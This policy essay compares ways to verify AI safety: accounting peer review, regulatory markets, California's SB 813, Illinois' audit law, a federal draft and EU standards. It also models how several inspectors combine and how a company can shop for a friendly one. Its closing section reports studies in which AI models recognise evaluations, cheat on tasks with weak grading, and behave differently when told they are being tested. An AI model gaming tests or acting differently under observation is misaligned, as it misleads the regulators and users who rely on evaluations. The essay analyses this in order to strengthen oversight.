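Accountants make a strong case that they should write these standards. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which announced a joint paper with the AICPA, presents the profession as "uniquely positioned" to close a gap in public trust. Accountants stand to earn fees from this, but an accountant who signs a careless report can face a lawsuit, expulsion and the loss of a career, which are risks most AI evaluators don't face.

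The accounting profession relies on peer review to catch careless work, with one firm inspecting a sample of another's finished engagements. If the reviewer finds work that did not meet professional standards, the reviewed firm may have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its completed engagements, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Under AICPA (2026) guidance, the reviewed firm selects its own reviewer, which is an obvious weakness.

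SOC 2 is now a test of whether this system works. Software vendors promise companies fast and easy reports, and accountants complain of pressure to cut corners to compete. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility*, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said that speed "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". The AICPA responded by planning early contact, from June 2026, with the reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work, and by warning members about contracts with software vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence, including any that limit the auditor's ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. A profession with no central body would have found it much harder to respond. But licensing and a code of conduct evidently did not prevent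 the pressure from building up.

Peer review is harder for AI audits than for financial audits. A reviewer can recalculate last year's depreciation, but can't repeat last year's test conversations if the developer has since retired the model. The reviewer would have to rely on saved prompts and replies, which let the reviewer check how the auditor graded the chatbot's answers, but not how the chatbot would have answered other questions. Auditors of AI systems should at least have to keep those records.

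The main objection to relying on professions is that professional discipline only enforces the existing standard. Personal liability gives auditors a strong reason to report honestly on whether a company met that standard, but it does not ensure that the standard tests the right things. Suppose an accountant correctly reports that a phone company followed its written process, and the company's chatbot then gives a teenager a terrible answer. The accountant has done nothing wrong and will face no penalty. The same is true of a certifier who correctly found that the company met ISO/IEC 42001.

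Liability could lead auditors to ask easier questions. An auditor who fears a lawsuit will prefer to check whether a chatbot can give the number of a crisis line rather than whether it recognises distress expressed in slang, because a finding about the latter is much easier to dispute in court. In audits under the Digital Services Act, firms were most confident about procedure, but the lack of technical criteria explains this at least as well as fear of liability does.

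The profession's rules offer a partial remedy, because accountants are not supposed to accept criteria that are incomplete or irrelevant to the report's readers. If peer reviewers enforced this rule strictly, they could fault an opinion on chatbot safety that rested only on paperwork, but they would need to know enough about AI to recognise the omission. According to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, the AICPA and CPA Canada urge accountants in a joint paper to help develop the criteria. Accountants can help make criteria checkable, but they have no special knowledge of how language models fail or how teenagers ask for help.

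Dividing the work, as ISAE 3000 already allows, would make more sense for the phone company. Counsellors and engineers would write the 300 conversations and grade the replies. The accountant would check that they ran every planned conversation, that nobody dropped the bad results, and that they tested the version in the app, and would then sign the report.

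## Laws that set the goal and approve private inspectors

Accountants' professional bodies can expel a member who signs a careless report, but they cannot make a phone company hire an auditor. A legislature can require the audit and decide which auditors qualify, what the company must achieve, and how courts must treat an audit. Several 2026 laws and bills do some of this and leave the technical work to private inspectors.

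### Regulatory markets

The theory behind many of these laws comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Hadfield and Clark first circulated the proposal in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark think governments face two problems with AI. The first is a "technical deficit", because legislators and regulators cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Most governments have responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies. This creates the second problem, a "democratic deficit", because private experts make choices that belong to the public. ISO and the IEC, for example, published a document in 2021 that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI systems. Engineers who choose between such measures on a standards committee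 answer to nobody outside it. In the rest of the economy, Hadfield and Clark point out, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to voters.

Their solution is for the government to set the outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The law requires companies to hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and may fine them. The government keeps measuring the results, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

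A state that did this for chatbots that talk to teenagers might require them to offer human help in at least 99% of conversations where a user discloses an intention to self-harm. One private regulator could run the 300 trial conversations every month. Another could write software that reads the live logs and flags missed cases, and the phone company would probably hire whichever cost less. To check a regulator, the state could sample 500 real disclosures from its clients. If the clients were just meeting the standard, the state would expect to find about five failures. If it found 15, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, and the regulator might lose its licence.

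Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, which the licence is supposed to guarantee. The government therefore has to measure quality. This is feasible for cars because police forces and insurers already count crashes. It is much harder in their advanced AI example, where private firms test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. To get a licence, a firm's testing would have to justify "high confidence" that the model does not make this easier, and a government expert group would decide what high confidence meant.

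Because nobody can count the attacks that a test prevented, the expert group would have to judge the testing methods directly, which is the kind of technical work that the government was assumed to do badly. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more experts, but they expect the job to be smaller because an agency might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

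A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven firms that inspect facial recognition software. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of ordinary people. A country that distrusted the panels could refuse to license that firm, and a software company could pick an inspector licensed in the countries where it wanted to sell. The company would deal with fewer sets of rules, while each country would keep its own goals.

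This approach fails if the government does not supervise the private inspectors. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight was badly underfunded before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They also warn that competition among inspectors may not develop in an industry with only two or three companies to regulate.

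None of the schemes below adopts the whole model.

| Scheme | Who writes the test | Who picks the inspector | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | The inspector, whose methods a state agency reviews | The company, if it wants an inspection | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, whose own safety framework the auditor checks | The developer | Publication, and a fine if the developer broke the law or its framework |
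| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | The inspector, subject to federal minimum standards | The developer, from those holding a federal licence | A report to the federal testing centre, possible referral to an attorney general, and possible fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Usually nobody, because the provider assesses itself | The provider may not sell the system until it complies |
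| EU code of practice, most advanced models | The developer and its outside evaluators | The developer | The developer must reconsider the risk, and may have to add safeguards or delay release |

### California drops the legal shield

SB 813, a California bill, would have the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI models that escape their developers' control. Once designated, an organization would certify AI models and applications, and withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements.

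Companies would have had a strong reason to want a certificate, because it was an "affirmative defense" to claims for personal injury or property damage. If the phone company's chatbot gave a teenager a terrible answer and the family sued, the company could have defeated the claim by showing that the chatbot had a valid certificate at the time. This defense might have worked even if the family proved that the company had been careless.

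The next version weakened this to a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care. The court would have assumed that the company was careful unless the family proved otherwise, for example by showing that staff had ignored the chatbot's alerts for a month. This is a big improvement for a family with such evidence, but a family might have trouble getting it because the company holds the logs.

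Legislators later also dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to designate the inspectors, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). By the summer of 2026, the bill also called for the commission to develop standards for AI audits, and it would take effect only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, passed too. The final amendments removed the commission and this condition. They gave the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, which must set criteria for inspectors but does not have to write a test.

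SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An applicant for IVO status must submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The agency must publish the application requirements and the criteria for judging applicants by 1 January 2028. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The criteria must cover expertise and independence, and an IVO may not accept a fee that depends on its findings.

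The law does not set an outcome for AI systems, although setting one is the government's main job in Hadfield and Clark's model. One applicant could propose to measure how well chatbots recognise distress, another to check whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends, and the agency could approve both. A parent who learned that a "state-designated" organisation had examined a chatbot would still have to find out what the organisation had looked for.

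Late amendments also changed the definition of an audit. An earlier version defined it as an assessment of whether an AI system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. The enacted text defines it as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that state law makes necessary. This is closer to the management-system audits under ISO/IEC 42001, which can miss a chatbot that behaves badly if the company is well run. To make up for this, the agency would have to use its criteria to require that applicants can test AI systems as well as review paperwork. It could do so because the law still defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

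Nobody has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. The enacted text replaces the legal shield with a provision that an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The phone company could offer its audit as evidence that it took care, but the family could use the same audit against the company if the inspector had listed a fault that nobody fixed.

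It is unclear which standards will qualify. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for inspectors, but the law does not require it to approve a list of standards for audits. A court may therefore have to decide whether the agency had "identified" the standard used in a particular audit. Companies will find it hard to judge an audit's value to them in advance, and some will probably not buy one.

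This is a better result for injured people than the original bill, which would have let a private certificate block their claims before anyone had shown that certificates for AI were reliable. But the inspectors California approves will have no guaranteed customers. Insurers, business customers or government buyers might start asking for an IVO's report. Stan and others have focused mostly on who will verify AI, but the demand for verification is at least as uncertain.

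### Illinois requires an audit of the developer's own rules

Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028, which guarantees auditors some customers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The phone company is not a frontier developer, but the company that supplies its language model might be.

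The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is now called, lets a developer choose any auditor who meets its requirements. The state does not license auditors. An auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

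The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on "frontier AI frameworks". A framework is a document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone to build a biological weapon. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, but the developer decides what to write about each. The subjects include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards for such a model, and the security of the model's weights.

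Suppose a developer commits in its framework to add safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through most of the steps in making a pathogen. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the necessary tests and added the safeguards. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer should have acted earlier, when the model could guide a beginner through half of the steps. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, but those firms check a company's figures against rules that the company did not write.

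The law also fines a developer that fails to follow its own framework. This improves on voluntary policies, which developers could ignore without breaking any law, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises two weeks of outside testing for every model breaks the law if it stops after ten days, while it would be much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. A careful auditor could report that a promise was too vague to check. The law allows this, because the report must include recommendations where the developer has materially departed from the requirements.

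The auditor's right of access is the law's greatest strength. METR had to negotiate for access, while an Illinois auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

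The public and the state see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the enacted text, state officials' access is also subject to redactions, although the California committee's summary of the bill described them as having access to the whole report. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy. But the law exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some. If a developer refuses to provide one, officials could be in the same position as the readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

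A critical report alone does not lead to a fine. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the penalties, has to show a violation, such as a missing audit, a false statement or a failure to keep a promise in the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The computing credits for METR's six days at OpenAI were worth about $400,000, so a thorough audit could easily cost as much as the fine for skipping it. Bad publicity will probably worry developers more than the first fine.

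If Congress passes a law with equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits, Illinois can let a developer comply with that law instead of the state's.

### Congress considers licences, and Virginia a study

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican of California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat of Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the American proposal that comes closest to a regulatory market. The federal testing centre, CAISI, would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have to retain one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

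An IVO would check that a developer had followed its framework, much as an auditor does in Illinois. It would also assess whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so a developer could no longer pass just by writing undemanding rules and obeying them. In the pathogen example, the IVO could report that the developer was waiting too long to add safeguards.

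The draft therefore has a public goal, which SB 813 lacks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the assessments would cover cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards and update important definitions. But two competent IVOs could disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a developer would have reason to prefer the more lenient one. CAISI would need to compare their judgements and correct the outliers.

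CAISI, which has been operating without a permanent director, is not ready for this. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, up from $15 million now according to Trahan's office, or $10 million according to the Associated Press. It would also let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. This much money would help a lot, but authorising it does not oblige Congress to provide it.

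IVOs would send their audits to CAISI and could refer violations to the US attorney general or the attorneys general of states that had opted in. A developer that broke the rules on frameworks and reports could be fined up to $1 million a day, and attorneys general could ask a court to order it to comply. Fines for a month of violations could reach $30 million, ten times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois.

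CAISI could revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, broke the rules or used obsolete methods. The ban on obsolete methods is sensible, because a good AI test may be useless a year later. The draft would also make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. A small non-profit might not dare to inspect a model that could do a billion dollars of damage if it could be sued for the losses. But immunity would remove the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the main reasons accountants have to be careful, and keeping IVOs careful would then depend almost entirely on CAISI's willingness to revoke licences.

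The small number of developers is also a problem. Tech Times names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would need audits. Even with twice that many, several IVOs would compete for a handful of clients, and an IVO that angered one of them could lose much of its income. CAISI might also end up with as many IVOs to supervise as there are developers, so Hadfield and Clark's hope that a few private regulators would be easier to supervise than 1,000 companies does not apply here. Regulatory markets look better suited to chatbots or hiring software, which thousands of companies use.

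An inspection every six months also depends on what records the developer has kept. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion article on a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, objects that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. METR could reconstruct the July events at OpenAI because the company had saved the agents' messages and reasoning. If an IVO arrived in December and found no logs, it could report only that they were missing.

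The biggest political obstacle is a provision, largely unrelated to audits, that would for three years override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Trahan's office argues that the override would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, which the states would help to enforce. The draft would leave in place state laws on how companies use AI, as well as ordinary product liability claims, so the teenager's family could still sue the phone company. Unions and consumer advocates objected anyway, and Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

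In late July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate House bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It has not become law. It is competing for attention with dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of them, from Senator Mark Warner, would create a framework for testing frontier models before release (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

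Virginia has been more cautious. According to DLA Piper, its SB 384, enacted in 2026, directs state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what its effects would be. The state currently has no test, approved inspectors or penalties. A study is reasonable because the state would otherwise have to guess how many competent inspectors exist and what they would charge. Virginia can also wait to see whether companies volunteer for inspection in California.

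### Europe's unfinished standards

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. The Act does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up mostly of national standards bodies, to work out such details in technical standards.

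If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". If a provider follows the standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption resembles the one that California abandoned, but it concerns compliance with the AI Act, not whether the provider took reasonable care towards someone its system has injured. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra expense and uncertainty, so the standard is likely to become the test of compliance in practice.

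Hadfield and Clark say this arrangement has a democratic deficit. Elected politicians decided that a hiring tool needs safeguards against bias, but a committee of experts, many of them from industry, will have a large say in how a provider measures that bias. The Commission keeps some control because it can reject a standard, or write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver one. New York's regulator chose a cruder measure, but it was clear which public authority had chosen it.

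Europe also makes limited use of outside inspectors. The provider of a hiring tool can assess its own system and declare that it complies. Independent "notified bodies" are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. A hiring tool that needs a yearly independent audit in New York City may therefore need none in Paris. Europe's penalties are much heavier, however. A noncompliant system cannot legally go on sale, national authorities can order a provider to withdraw it, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

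The standards are very late. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, which was well before the main high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements until the standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. New York's regulator had a formula in use less than two years after the city passed its law, but a government that wants a large committee to agree on a better test should expect to wait longer.

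The EU could not wait for harmonised standards for the most advanced general-purpose models, because their developers' legal duties began in August 2025. Independent experts, overseen by the Commission's AI Office, instead drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign and follow the code can more easily show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

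That chapter commits developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to have qualified independent evaluators test the models, in addition to the developers' own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through it. A developer can also go ahead without evaluators if it looked for them early and found none who were qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could become important because few people can do this work, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to search hard for them.

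The code leaves most choices to the developer, which selects the evaluators and decides, under its own safety framework, whether their results are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead, which may mean holding the model back. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same basic measures, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments, in American state bills and international rules. European developers of advanced models could therefore write undemanding frameworks too.

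The AI Office has stronger powers to deal with this than Illinois officials do. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, which is enough to discourage it from hiring a lenient evaluator.

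## Many standards compared with one test

A developer gains a lot by hiring a lenient evaluator if that evaluator's approval is enough, but little if a strict one also has to approve its model. Replacing one official test with several inspectors can therefore make the public safer or less safe, depending on how the law or the buyer combines their verdicts.

### Three inspections of one chatbot

Suppose the phone company's chatbot has a dangerous flaw, and any single inspection has a 30% chance of missing it. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) With one official test, the flawed chatbot passes 30% of the time. If three inspectors who work independently must all approve it, it passes only when all three miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. If approval from any one of the three is enough, it passes unless all three catch the flaw, so the probability rises to 1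 − 0.7³, or 65.7%.

Requiring a chatbot to pass all three inspections also holds back good products. If each inspection wrongly fails a sound chatbot 10% of the time, at least one of the three will fail it 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The company might then spend months looking for a fault that doesn't exist, or make the chatbot so cautious that it is useless. Requiring only two passes out of three makes false alarms rare, but it catches only slightly more flaws than a single test.

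All of this assumes that the inspectors make their mistakes independently. They may not, if they trained in the same places and use the same tools. Suppose 20% of dangerous flaws escape every method in use, perhaps because every inspector writes trial messages in tidy adult English. If each inspector still misses 30% of flaws overall, each must miss 12.5% of the detectable ones (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). The flawed chatbot now passes all three inspections with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%.

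| What the company needs | Flawed chatbot passes, independent inspectors | Flawed chatbot passes, shared blind spot | Sound chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on one official test | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Passes from all three inspectors | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| Passes from two of the three | 21.6% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| A pass from any one of the three | 65.7% | 46.4% | 0.1% |

Varying the inspectors' methods matters more than adding inspectors. A tenth inspector with the same blind spot would not lower the 20% any further. Two inspectors whose methods had nothing in common would both miss the flaw only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). For example, one could run the 300 trial conversations while the other read the logs of real ones.

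If a company chooses its inspector and can keep reports private, as some New York employers did with their bias audits, it can in effect pass on its best result out of three. No legislature would knowingly write such a rule. A company with a flawed chatbot and the money for seven inspections has a 92% chance of at least one pass, and its customers would see only that one. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with unflattering drug trials, and many countries now require them to register a trial before it starts. A register of AI inspections would let customers ask about the six results the company didn't publish.

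### Choosing a friendly inspector

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of shopping in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). Their main example was a technology's owner choosing among standard-setting bodies. The owner wants people to adopt the technology, but potential users don't know how good it is. A certifier can find out, though it cares partly about the users and partly about the owner. The owner picks the certifier, and the users then decide how much to trust its approval.

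In an example with illustrative numbers, a business is considering buying a chatbot whose value, after subtracting the price and any harm, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +6. A strict inspector approves only chatbots worth more than zero, or 37.5% of them. A lenient inspector approves everything above −5, or 69%. The chatbots it approves are still worth +0.5 on average, so the business will buy one with its approval. The seller therefore prefers the lenient inspector. An inspector that approved everything above −8 would not help the seller, because the average approved chatbot would be worth −1 and the business would ignore the certificate.

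A seller with a worse reputation has fewer inspectors to choose from. If its chatbots are worth anything from −14 to +2, those approved by the inspector with a cut-off of −5 are worth −1.5 on average, so nobody buys. The seller has to find an inspector with a cut-off above −2. Lerner and Tirole's central result is that owners of weaker technologies turn to more credible certifiers or make concessions to users, such as a lower price, while owners of strong technologies can use friendly certifiers.

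So shopping for a lenient inspector has a limit, provided that buyers know how lenient each one is. A bank's head of security might know, but most parents won't. If parents treat all certificates alike, the company's best choice is the most lenient inspector it can find, and strict inspectors would then lose their clients.

Supporters of competing private inspectors expect the opposite. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of a February 2026 workshop, holds that competition among IVOs "drives a race to the top on evaluations". Fathom is a non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, so it is defending its own proposal. Its prediction is plausible for inspectors who sell to expert buyers or who can lose a licence for poor work. But the same summary reports that industry demand for independent assurance is still weak, largely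 because few people know about it. Customers cannot reward strict inspectors if they have barely heard of any.

### Paying inspectors to keep looking

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could use money to keep inspectors strict in a regulatory market. In the model, a private regulator either invests in good tools and staff or saves the money. AI companies see which it has done, and they may always develop their systems carefully, always be reckless, or be careful only when the regulator has invested.

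Companies can gain by skipping safety measures because they develop AI systems faster without them. In most of their results, Bova and colleagues set the prize for bringing a new system to market at 100 per unit of development time and the cost of safety measures at 1. A company that skips these measures works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its prize. Two careful companies win equally often and earn 49 each. A reckless company racing a careful one earns 100 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 60, so each company has an incentive to skip safety measures. If both do, they earn only 30 each.

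In the model, a good regulator catches a reckless company 60% of the time and slows it to half the safe speed. At that speed, the company wins one race in three against a careful rival. Its expected earnings fall from 60 to 44 (24 from the times it escapes and 20 from the times the regulator catches it). It would earn 49 by being careful, so the regulator deters it from being reckless.

But good tools cost the regulator 1 more than it can recover from its clients. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to make up the difference with a payment of 1.2. A "bounty" goes to a regulator that catches a reckless company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator fails to catch a reckless company. The table shows what the regulator earns with these values, assuming that a regulator without good tools catches nobody.

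| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no good tools | Vigilant payment, good tools | Vigilant payment, no good tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only when the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, the government pays the regulator only when it catches a reckless company. A larger bounty would make good tools profitable while companies were reckless. But once companies noticed the tools and became careful, the regulator would have nobody left to catch and would lose money on its investment. It would then stop investing, and the companies would become reckless again. The vigilant payment rewards the regulator for deterring recklessness. When companies adjust to what they see, a regulator paid this way earns 0.2 with good tools and nothing without them.

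Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Under bounties, regulators gave up on good tools and companies stayed reckless. Under vigilant payments, many regulators invested in good tools, but some did not. The top row of the table helps to explain why. If companies become careful whatever the regulator does, a regulator without good tools keeps the whole 1.2, and standards slip until companies become reckless again.

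The payment must also exceed *c* / (1 − *p*²), where *c* is the extra cost of good tools and *p* is the chance that a regulator without them catches a reckless company. This minimum rises from *c* when *p* is 0 to about 1.33*c* when *p* is 0.5, because a regulator without good tools is then more likely to get away with not having them.

Nobody has yet run a regulatory market for AI that could confirm this theoretical model, and it fits the most advanced developers badly because there are far fewer than 50 of them. Its practical advice is still useful. SB 813's ban on fees tied to findings should rule out bounties from clients, but no American scheme described above would take back an inspector's fee for missing a flaw. To do that, the government would have to discover the flaw some other way, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. If the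 government's monitors used the same tests as the private regulators, they would miss the same flaws.

### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test for years. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable measuring equipment and drove them around Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

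Their report, published in May 2014, compared the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, with the US legal limit. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route. Its results suggested that the Volkswagens' high readings were not caused by faulty equipment or an unachievable limit. When the engineers tested the two Volkswagens on rollers in the California air regulator's laboratory, both met the limit.

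Volkswagen had programmed the cars to recognise the official test. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It switched the emission controls fully on when these matched the test's fixed routine and used much weaker controls otherwise. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the limit, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

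If ten more laboratories had run the official test, the cars would have passed every time. The engineers found the problem because their method differed from the regulator's, but they didn't know why the cars behaved as they did and had no power to make Volkswagen explain. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix the fault. It confessed only after federal and Californian regulators kept testing and threatened not to approve its models for the following year.

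The engineers still needed the official test's limit to show how bad the road results were. In 2017 the European Union began to require road tests for new types of car, adopting a method that outsiders had used to challenge the official test.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models can learn to detect a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, covers a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one test the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

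The 96% figure does not mean that the model misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was testing it. A model could also suspect a test during ordinary work, in which case its suspicion would not help it tell the two apart. An inspector most needs to know whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that a model's awareness of being tested sometimes affects what it does. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states and scored how far the model had treated a situation as a test. They connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.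 Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It tested only the wording that had looked most telling in earlier work, so the usual effect may be smaller.

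The choice of test also affected the ranking. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task with unintended flaws from a different benchmark, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploited weak grading about equally often. A regulator that used only the first benchmark would have concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats three times as often as Fable 5.2.

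In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The tests gave agents long tasks and checked how they responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. A regulator relying on these tests would have been too pessimistic about how the models behave in real use.

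Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose. Regulators normally have to publish what they are testing, so a model given or trained on the regulation may identify the purpose of an official test as well as the inspector can. A fixed public test could then become easier to pass each year without the models becoming any safer.

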